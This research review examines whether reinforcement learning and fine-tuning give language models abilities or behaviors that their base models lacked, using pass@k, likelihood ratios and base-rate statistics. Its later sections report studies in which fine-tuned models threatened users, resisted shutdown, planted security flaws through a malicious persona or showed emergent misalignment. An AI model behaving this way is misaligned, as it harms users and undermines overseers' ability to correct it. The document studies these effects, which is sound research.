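The mathematics experiments compared Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B with versions trained by RLVR. Models had up to 128 attempts per problem on most benchmarks and up to 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AMC23. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. The 7-billion-parameter base model is listed as solving 23 AIME 2024 problems and the trained model as solving 19, all of them among those 23.

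The curves can cross. For example, a base model might solve each of 100 problems with a probability of 10% per attempt, and training might make it always solve 60 of them and never the other 40. With one attempt per problem, the score rises from 10% to 60%. With 64 attempts, the base model solves 99.9% of the problems and the trained model still solves 60%.

A correct final answer doesn't always mean correct reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of finding the right one within 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues removed 12 of the 30 problems because the base model could sometimes guess their answers without any working. They read the solutions to the hardest remaining problems, which a model solved in less than 5% of attempts. The base model had at least one valid solution for five of six problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the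 trained model for four of six. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the figures were 24 of 25 and 23 of 25.

Even hand-checking can miss errors. The paper prints one of the base model's solutions as correct although it contains two arithmetic mistakes. The problem is about residents who own rings, golf clubs, spades and candy. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then adds 437 and twice 234 and gets 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel, so the final answer of 73 is right. The method is right too, so the solution is still some evidence of ability, but a strict grader would reject it.

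Later studies support the main finding. Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B-Base and its trained version on 120 AIME problems. The trained version led by 9.5 points with one attempt per problem, but with 256 attempts it solved 61.4% and the base model solved 61.6%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got right only after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, but this is a fairly easy test because 23.5% of its single attempts at them were already correct.

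Yue and colleagues contrast RLVR with distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's traces. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, had a clearly higher pass@k than its base model for both small and large k. This suggests that training can raise pass@k above the base model's level. But the evidence comes from only one distilled model, and its training data differed from the RLVR model's.

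### Problems gained and lost

Two models can have the same pass@k but solve different problems. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, therefore compared models problem by problem, using up to 8,192 attempts in mathematics and up to 2,048 on most other tasks. All the starting models in the table had already learned to reason through further training, so none is a base model.

| Trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost | Never solved |
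|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL-1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

If training changed nothing, random sampling would still produce gains and losses, in about equal numbers. Chance can't plausibly explain 163 losses and 36 gains. For the Phi model, which had 23 losses and 16 gains, chance would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time.

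"Lost" doesn't mean that the probability is zero. By the 3/N rule, the success rate after 8,192 failures could still be as high as 0.037%. Wu and colleagues note that even rare false positives from the answer checker matter with so many attempts.

Rewarding correct answers need not cause these losses. Wu and colleagues prove that an ideal update, which multiplies the probability of every correct answer to a problem by the same factor, cannot lower pass@k. Real training falls short of this ideal. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) found that after RLVR, models gave less varied final answers even to questions the base model almost never got right. On such questions, a model may repeatedly give a wrong answer and stop producing the right one it occasionally gave before.

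Supervised fine-tuning did better on this measure. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problems with supervised fine-tuning and with DAPO. On Minerva, DAPO solved more problems with one attempt (40.8% to 36.0%), but supervised fine-tuning solved more with 256 (66.9% to 55.2%). Across six benchmarks, supervised fine-tuning never reduced the number of problems solved with 256 attempts, while DAPO reduced it on four.

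### More varied tokens, less varied answers

Wu and colleagues also compared token entropy with answer entropy, using 32 responses per problem. Answer entropy groups the responses by final answer and measures how evenly they are spread across those answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Token entropy (nats) | Answer entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 54.5% | 0.44 | 1.30 |
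| The same after ProRL | 65.4% | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 43.0% | 0.18 | 1.61 |
| The same after DAPO | 61.3% | 0.29 | 0.61 |

In both pairs, training made the tokens less predictable but the answers more predictable. This is possible because many differently worded traces can lead to the same answer. Answer entropy fell in every model, but token entropy didn't always rise, and it fell in the AceReason and Skywork models.

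These figures also suggest that a trained model's text doesn't always have a lower perplexity under the base model than the base model's own text. Because the KL per token can't be negative, text from one model must average at least as many nats per token under another model as the entropy per token of the model that wrote it. If the entropies in the table hold at temperature 1, text from the DAPO model averages at least 0.29 nats per token under Qwen2.5-32B, compared with 0.18 for the base model's own text, so the DAPO model's text would have the higher perplexity.

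Wu and colleagues avoid the problem with the coins by measuring the perplexity of a third model's traces under both the starting checkpoint and ProRL. Because both score the same text, the entropy of the model that wrote it cancels out in the comparison. On Olympiad problems that only ProRL solved, the perplexity of DeepSeek-R1's traces fell from 1.41 to 1.28, a log-likelihood ratio of about 0.10 nats per token in ProRL's favor. On AIME 2024 problems that only the starting checkpoint solved, the perplexity of Claude Sonnet 4's traces rose from 1.70 to 2.12, about 0.22 nats per token against ProRL. The changes match the gains and losses, though version 1 of ProRL gained only three Olympiad problems.

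### Evidence that reinforcement learning can go further

ProRL is a method for unusually long reinforcement learning that uses a KL penalty and regularly resets the reference model. According to Wu and colleagues, ProRL's developers argue that base models catch up mainly in fields where they were already well trained, and that RLVR can greatly extend reasoning elsewhere. Several of ProRL's developers also co-wrote *The Invisible Leash?*.

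The tests by Wu and colleagues partly support the claim. On a task of coloring 20-vertex graphs, ProRL succeeded in 88% of single attempts and the starting checkpoint in none. After 4,096 attempts, ProRL had solved every problem and the checkpoint had solved 90%. On a task called boxnet, ProRL was still ahead after 16,384 attempts, by 49% to 35%.

The base model solves 90% of the graph problems when given 4,096 attempts at each. If all the problems are equally hard, it succeeds on about one attempt in 1,800. Raising that rate to 88% requires a KL divergence of only about 6 nats, about as much as choosing the best of 1,000 answers. The change looks like a new ability when each model gets one attempt, and it still matters to a user who asks once, because the model goes from almost always failing to usually succeeding.

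An improvement in formatting can also look like an improvement in ability. The starting checkpoint often wrote answers in a form that the checking program rejected, so Wu and colleagues changed the prompts and the program to accept them. Without these changes, some of ProRL's advantage would have come from learning the expected format.

Longer training brings further gains, but these don't settle the dispute. *BroRL* (2025) continued from a ProRL checkpoint that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps. Raising the number of attempts per training prompt from 16 to 512 brought the average mathematics score to 63.0, while the original method peaked at 62.1. An average score can rise without the model solving any problem it couldn't solve before.

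Common methods learn only from problems that the model sometimes solves, because they compare several answers to the same problem and get no signal if all of them fail. At a success rate of one in 2,000, a group of eight answers contains a correct one only 0.4% of the time. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) address this by finding the problems that a model can barely solve or can't solve within 256 attempts. In each of three rounds, they fine-tune the model on a stronger model's traces for 20 such problems and then apply reinforcement learning. Average pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Much of this gain may come from the stronger model's traces, since distillation alone can extend what a model solves.

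Other researchers have tested whether models can combine skills in new ways, and their results conflict. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than in training and build expressions with structures they had not seen. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning extended two-step combinations to between three and five steps, but only if earlier fine-tuning had included some combined problems.

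*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, suggests that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on how close a task is to the limits of the base model. Training mostly improves selection on tasks the base model already succeeds at, and may produce new behavior on tasks it narrowly fails. This fits most of these results, but it is hard to test unless researchers measure the base model's success rate before training.

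### How to report a trace

A useful report on a trace gives its length, the total log-likelihood ratio, the log-likelihood ratio per token, and how the total accumulates over the trace. If L(m) is the log-likelihood ratio of the first m tokens and T is the trace's length, then L(T) − L(m) is the log-likelihood ratio of the remaining tokens, which compares how likely the two models are to produce them given the first m.

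In a hypothetical example, a trace of 6,000 tokens solves a counting problem. The opening contributes 3 nats. Around token 2,000, the trained model checks whether it has counted anything twice, which contributes 7 nats. Small differences in wording add 0.005 nats per token throughout. The last column shows how often the base model solves the problem if it continues alone from that point.

| Point in the trace | Ratio so far (nats) | Ratio for the rest (nats) | Base model's success rate from here |
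|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 40 | 0.1% |
| After the opening | 3 | 37 | 0.1% |
| Just before the check | 13 | 27 | 0.1% |
| Just after the check | 20 | 20 | 80% |

The total of 40 nats means the base model is about 2 × 10¹⁷ times less likely than the trained model to write this trace. That is strong evidence about which model wrote it, but it doesn't measure ability, since the base model still solves the problem about once in 1,000 attempts. The average of 0.007 nats per token is useful for comparing traces of different lengths. It is even less informative about ability, because it would be the same if all 40 nats came from differences in wording.

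A jump in the cumulative curve marks a choice that the trained model makes much more readily than the base model, and a steady slope marks a persistent difference, often in style. In this example, we can separate the effect of the check on success from that of the 20 nats of wording after it only by letting the base model continue from different points. The base model succeeds 0.1% of the time when it continues from just before the check and 80% of the time when it continues from just after, so the check matters. The later wording makes the exact text less probable, but the base model usually succeeds without it.

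Real curves are likely to be messier. Zhang and colleagues examined 38 correct responses to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. The base and trained models wrote these responses together, much as in cross-sampling, and the trained model changed the text about 240 times per response. The first fifth of the text contained 26% of the changes, and three quarters of all changes were ordinary differences in wording. A cumulative curve for such a text would probably climb throughout, making the important steps hard to see.

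A jump in the likelihood ratio at a token doesn't prove that the token helps. The trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per response and the base model 0.3 times, so the word probably has a high ratio in many places. But when Zhang and colleagues used a fixed rule to insert "Wait" into the base model's text, accuracy fell from 10.0% to 4.5%. The word seems to help only where the model has something to check.

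The curve should keep the sign of each term, because training makes some tokens less probable. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, shows that the sign is useful. The team replaced tokens in a base model's text with the trained model's choices, starting with the tokens whose probability had fallen most. Replacing about 10% of tokens this way was enough to match the trained model's accuracy. Choosing positions by KL divergence took more replacements, probably because the divergence can be large even where the base model has already picked a good token.

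Success rates from different starting points are the most direct evidence about ability, but a long prefix may contain most of the solution. If the base model succeeds only after reading 90% of a trace, this shows that it can finish the calculation but leaves open whether it could have found the idea. Researchers should also report the success rate from the problem alone, and the success rate from prefixes of the same length taken from the base model's own failed attempts, for comparison. If success is too rare to count directly, the rare-event estimators described earlier may help, though nobody has shown that they work on traces of this length.

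## Which measure supports a claim that a behavior is unprecedented

Researchers disagree about whether the reasoning, refusals, threats and apparent preferences of fine-tuned models were already present in their base models. The claim that "the base model would never do this" can mean at least four things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Measure that bears on it | Result that would refute it |
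|---|---|---|
| Exact text: the base model would not write this text | Probability of the whole text under the base model | The base model writes it word for word at a noticeable rate |
| One prompt: it would rarely show this behavior after this prompt | Behavior probability after that prompt | A rate above a threshold set in advance |
| Any prompt: it would rarely show it after any reasonable prompt | Highest behavior probability over many prompts | One reasonable prompt after which the behavior is common |
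| No reuse: the behavior uses nothing learned in pretraining | Experiments on the model's internals | Disabling something learned in pretraining stops the behavior |

The claim that a base model would almost never produce a particular text word for word is true of almost any long text it hasn't memorized, even one it wrote itself. A log-likelihood ratio between the fine-tuned and base models is more informative, but it still covers only one wording of the behavior.

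The one-prompt claim needs a definition of "rarely", such as less than once in 10,000 outputs. If no sample shows the behavior, the 3/N rule gives an upper bound on its rate. A small sequence KL can give a lower bound.

A single prompt can refute the claim that no reasonable prompt elicits the behavior from the base model, but no finite search can prove it. "Reasonable" has to exclude prompts that describe or demonstrate the behavior, because a base model can copy a pattern from its prompt.

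The table leaves out per-token averages because none of these claims is about the average prediction. These averages can help locate a change, but they don't show whether the base model could have produced the behavior.

### Absence from the training data

A model can give high probability to text that it never saw, so failing to find a text in the pretraining data does not show that the base model was unlikely to produce it. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) lists texts that models still completed after those texts were filtered out of the training data. They include a numbered list of American presidents, a run of consecutive dates and the rest of an alphabet. A model can work out such text from a pattern or assemble it from other documents.

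*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats the experiment with OLMo-2-1B. The researchers selected 1,000 passages where the model, given 25 tokens, produced the next 25 exactly, and removed every verbatim copy of them from the pretraining data. A model trained on the filtered data could still complete some of them. Many of the memorized passages were software licenses and other boilerplate, which probably survived as near-copies that differ by a word or two.

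Finding a precedent for a behavior in the base model's training data doesn't show that the model is likely to produce it. If a document appears once among 10 billion, a model that matched its training data perfectly would write it only once in 10 billion unprompted samples.

### Choosing a prompt and a format

Chat models receive their input in a format that uses markers to separate the user's turns from the assistant's. A base model may not have learned what these markers mean. Using the same format for both models can therefore make the base model produce nonsense, while using different formats makes it hard to separate the effect of fine-tuning from the effect of the format.

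*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) used plain prompts for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which couldn't parse the chat format, and chat-formatted prompts for the fine-tuned version. Vocabulary from the philosophy of mind stayed below a noise floor of about 9% in the base model and reached 25% to 34% after fine-tuning. The paper suggests that training amplified an existing way of writing, but acknowledges that the difference in format could have affected the comparison. A rate below the noise floor is also compatible with zero, so these figures can't show whether the base model already wrote this way.

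The wording of a prompt can affect how often a model refuses as much as training does. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and their chat versions. The base models refused 48% on average and the chat models 90%. In a follow-up test, the base model Pythia-12B refused 13% of requests when the prompt only labeled the user and the assistant. When a sentence describing a helpful and polite assistant was added, it refused all of them, though often by claiming that it didn't understand or couldn't help. The weights were the same in both cases, so whether Pythia rarely refuses depends on the prompt.

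Testing both models in both formats is a good way to separate the effect of the weights from that of the format. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, did this with 120 pairs of base and fine-tuned models, which predicted 10,050 human decisions in games such as bargaining. With each model in its usual format, the base model predicted better in 9.7 comparisons for every one it lost. The ratio was 5.0 to 1 when both models used plain text and 5.3 to 1 when both used the chat format. The format seems to account for part of the base models' lead, but they still won most comparisons when both models used the same format. *As a Language Model* (2026) uses the same design to study how models refer to themselves.

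Shapira and colleagues read the probabilities of the possible answers directly and rescaled them to add up to 1. This is unreliable if a model puts most of its probability on other words. For example, if a model gives "accept" a probability of 0.002 and "reject" 0.001, rescaling makes it appear to accept 67% of the time, even though it almost never gives either answer. They therefore excluded pairs in which either model gave the answers less than 80% of its probability on average. Base models fell far below this threshold on some plainly worded prompts.

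A prompt can also change how readily a model gives an answer without changing its ability to tell cases apart. *Represented but misread* (2026) measures both for models that judge whether a text came from a person or an AI. In the base version of Qwen3 8B, raising the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80% moved the answer threshold by 1.73 standard deviations but changed the ability to distinguish the two kinds of text by only 0.04. A threshold shift of that size is enough to raise the share of "AI" answers from 50% to 96% on the same texts. A researcher who tried only one prompt could mistake the effect of the threshold for a lack of ability.

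The label "base model" also needs checking, because pretraining data can include instruction-following examples. Commenters on Kissane and colleagues' post pointed out that Qwen2's did, and suspected the same of the Qwen 1.5 model in the study. If so, that model's refusals may come from the kind of data developers normally use for fine-tuning.

### What four samples per prompt can exclude

Even with a good prompt, a low base rate is hard to measure. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) searched for ordinary-looking training sets that cause unexpected behavior, such as threatening the user or answering as if it were the nineteenth century. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on sets of about 150 examples and found 6,575 sets that did so. They compared the results with the chat version of the model before this training, so the behavior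 is new relative to a model that had already been fine-tuned.

To estimate how often the reference model showed each behavior, the researchers sampled four responses to each of 75 to 96 prompts. A judge model scored every response from 0 to 1. They then resampled the prompts and responses 2,000 times to get a 95% confidence interval. They call the upper end of this interval the elicitation floor. A training set counts only if the fine-tuned model's average score is above that floor.

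For threats and for the nineteenth-century persona, all the reference model's scores were zero. Resampling zeros gives only zeros, so the floor was also zero, but the true rate could be higher. The threat test used 384 responses to 96 prompts, so by the 3/N rule the average rate over these prompts could still be as high as 0.78%. For the nineteenth-century persona, with 324 responses, it could be as high as 0.93%.

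Ye and colleagues partly guard against this by also requiring at least three responses with a score above zero from the fine-tuned model, which answers each prompt once. If the true rate of threats were 0.78% and training changed nothing, a set of 96 new responses would still pass this test about 4% of the time. This safeguard is reasonable for one training set, but some could pass by chance when researchers screen thousands. Ye and colleagues report that some side effects did not reappear when they repeated the training.

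If none of the four samples for a prompt shows the behavior, its probability after that prompt could still be as high as 53% at 95% confidence. The full set of 384 samples can rule out threats being common on average, but a behavior with a rate of one in 1,000 would still have a 68% chance of not appearing. These samples are enough to detect a clear increase, which is what the study needed, but they can't show that a behavior had no precedent.

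A behavior's base rate can also be low because another behavior blocks it. Many of the training sets made the model resist being shut down. Ye and colleagues think this happened because the reference model often answered prompts about shutdown with disclaimers or stock refusals, and training made it more willing to engage with them.

### Why output probabilities can't settle reuse

Two models can produce the same outputs by different internal means, so we can't tell from a behavior's rate whether it reuses something from pretraining. Kissane and colleagues found a "refusal direction" by comparing a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. Removing this direction almost eliminated refusals in the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, just as it does in chat models. This suggests that fine-tuning strengthened a mechanism that already existed.

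The base model LLaMA 1 7B also refused about half of the harmful requests, but removing the refusal direction didn't stop the refusals. Removing the chat version's own direction stopped its refusals, while removing the base model's direction didn't. Fine-tuning seems to have added or changed the refusal mechanism in this model, even though the base model's refusal rate was similar to the average for the three. The evidence covers only three models, and LLaMA 1 may have behaved differently because it was less capable.

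Base models can also behave similarly despite having learned different things. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) compares ordinary pretraining with pretraining that included material on a desired persona from the start. At the end of pretraining, the two models scored 49.3% and 52.1% on a test of the intended values, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of the gap appeared only after fine-tuning. Sampling the base models would have suggested that the added material hardly mattered.

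Internal experiments offer better evidence, though they vary in strength. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) finds that simple classifiers can read emotional content from a base model's activations as accurately as from a fine-tuned model's. This shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) finds that directions for character traits taken from early pretraining checkpoints still change those traits when added to the fully trained model's activations. This shows that a direction from early pretraining can produce the behavior. To show that the model normally relies on that direction, researchers would have to remove it and see the behavior disappear.

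Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose measuring how much information a model needs to perform a task. They define conditional task complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score when it has access to the model's weights:

C(task at score δ | weights) = length of the shortest program that uses the weights and scores at least δ

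The difference between the program length needed with the model's weights and the length needed without them measures how much the model already contains about the task. Both lengths are needed because a program that adds the same sentence to every answer is short whether or not it can use a model. In the experiments, programs as small as 151 kilobytes could adapt a model to perform well on some tasks. Reaching the best performance often took megabytes or gigabytes from a pretrained checkpoint, but far less from a fine-tuned one.

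Task complexity can be low even when the behavior is extremely rare. If a short program can recognize the behavior, a short program can also produce it by sampling from the base model until it appears, although this takes a long time. Task complexity therefore measures reuse more directly than output probability does. It can't be computed exactly, but the length of any working program is an upper limit on it. Finding a short program is therefore evidence of reuse, while failing to find one is only weak evidence against it.

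The no-reuse claim is false for almost every behavior if taken literally. For example, a threat in fluent English reuses the model's knowledge of English. The claim is worth testing only if it specifies which part of the behavior is supposed to be new, such as a goal or a strategy.

### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, or personas, because predicting a text requires predicting the people in it. On this theory, later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, so most of the Assistant's character is reused from pretraining.

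One account treats fine-tuning as updating on evidence. The base model has a distribution over what the Assistant might be like, and each training example raises the probability of the personas more likely to have given that answer. Suppose a model gives a 1% probability to a malicious assistant and 99% to a benign one. A malicious assistant would plant a security flaw in 20% of its code and a benign one in 1%. One example with a planted flaw raises the probability of the malicious persona to 17%, a second to 80% and a third to 99%. The model would then behave maliciously even in conversations unrelated to code. This could explain emergent misalignment, in which training on insecure code leads a model to say it wants to harm people.

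A stricter version, "fine-tuning = conditioning", treats the fine-tuned model as the base model's predictions given extra evidence about the author. If that were exactly right, the sequence KL would stay below a fixed limit however long the text, as in the earlier example of a careful mathematician. In the insecure-code example, selecting the malicious persona would produce a sequence KL of at most 4.6 nats.

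Marks and colleagues consider the strict version somewhat too strong because fine-tuned models contain some internal features that base models lack, though in one study these made up less than 1% of features. They also warn that reused features may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would bias the evidence toward reuse. The broader theory also allows for new abilities. For example, no persona from pretraining knows Anthropic's format for calling software tools, so the model has to learn it later.

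Marks and colleagues are also unsure how much of a model's behavior the Assistant explains. On one view, the underlying model has goals of its own and plays the Assistant. On the opposite view, the model works like a computer's operating system, and any goals belong to the characters it runs. Between these views, training might create a simple mechanism that switches between personas to serve a goal that none of them has. They expect that much more training after pretraining could weaken the case for reuse.

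A commenter on a forum copy of the essay *the persona selection model* objected that the theory could have explained the opposite results equally well. If training on insecure code hadn't made models malicious, its defenders could have said that most insecure code comes from well-meaning beginners. A reply defending the essay cited a result that is harder to explain both ways, in which models trained to use outdated bird names began to answer as if they lived in the nineteenth century. That is a fair reply, but predictions made before an experiment would be stronger evidence. Ye and colleagues suggest testing such theories on their collection of training sets.

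Another commenter suspected that some of GPT-4o's unhealthy interactions with users had no counterpart in the pretraining data. Even if that is right, the base model might still produce such interactions after a suitable prompt, and they might draw on characters it had learned.

### The coin-flip test

Marks and colleagues also tested whether the Assistant's preferences affect text outside its own turn. They wrote a message in which a user flips a coin to decide which of two tasks to give the Assistant, and they ended the message just before the result. Heads meant a probability problem, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes, and tails meant a harmful programming task, which it dislikes. Claude continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%.

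A single example can't show whether a model prefers the task or the word "heads". The researchers therefore paired each of five liked tasks with each of five disliked ones and tried the liked task on both sides of the coin, which made 50 inputs. They rescaled the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" to add up to 1. Claude systematically favored the outcome that led to the liked task, while its base model typically gave each outcome about 50%.

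The 88% and the 50% are on different scales because only the 50% is rescaled. Rescaling the 88% gives 99%. If we take the 88% at face value and assume that only two words are possible, the KL divergence from a fair coin is 0.33 nats; with 99%, it is 0.63 nats. The per-token KL, the sequence KL and the KL between the two behavior rates are the same here because the behavior is a single token and its wording can't vary.

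For the single word "heads", a shift from 50% to 88% is clearly amplification, because the base model already writes it half the time and fine-tuning less than doubles that rate.

The answer changes if the behavior is favoring the liked task, which is a pattern across many inputs. The base model shows little sign of this pattern after these prompts. A model that favored the liked task 88% of the time would do so on about 44 of the 50 inputs. The probability that a fair coin lands heads at least 44 times in 50 is about one in 60 million, so the pattern is surprising even though no single output is.

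For this family of prompts, the test therefore supports a one-prompt claim about the preference. It doesn't support an any-prompt claim, because the base model might show the same preference if the text first described someone hoping for the probability problem. It also doesn't show where the preference came from. Marks and colleagues note that the preference could belong to the underlying model, or that the Assistant's traits could be leaking into other text.

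### A longer behavior on which the measures disagree

Per-token and whole-sequence measures lead to different conclusions when a behavior takes several sentences. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a contract. In 90% of its replies, the fine-tuned model follows the summary with a short passage that names the most ambiguous clause, gives a second reading of it and explains which reading the summary relies on. The base model does this in one reply out of 5,000.

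In a typical reply of 600 tokens, the higher rate of the behavior adds 8.4 nats to the log-likelihood ratio, and small preferences in wording add 0.02 nats per token, or 12 nats over the whole reply.

| Measure | Result | What it seems to suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Mean per token | 0.034 nats | Training changed almost nothing |
| Whole reply | 20.4 nats | The base model is 700 million times less likely to write this |
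| Behavior after this prompt | 0.02% to 90% | The behavior became 4,500 times as common |

All three results are correct. The per-token average is small because most of the reply is an ordinary summary. The whole-reply figure supports the exact-text claim, but more than half of it comes from wording unrelated to the ambiguous clause.

The behavior rate supports the one-prompt claim if "rarely" means less than once in 1,000 replies. A researcher who drew 1,000 samples from the base model would have an 82% chance of seeing no examples of the behavior, and might wrongly conclude that it was new.

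Suppose the researcher starts the base model's reply with the heading "Memo to the supervising partner", and the behavior then appears 40% of the time. This refutes the any-prompt claim, since the heading mentions neither ambiguity nor second readings. The heading could also explain the original rate of one in 5,000, if the base model writes it on its own in one reply out of 2,000 and adds the passage in 40% of those.

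The no-reuse claim now looks doubtful but has not been ruled out. Fine-tuning did more than make the model write as it does after the heading, since that would have produced a rate of 40%, not 90%. It may have strengthened a careful junior lawyer's habit that the base model had already learned, or it may have built a separate mechanism with similar results, as may have happened with refusals in LLaMA 1. To find out which, the researcher could look for an internal direction that distinguishes the base model's memos from its other summaries, remove it from the fine-tuned model, and check whether the passage disappears while the summaries stay intact.
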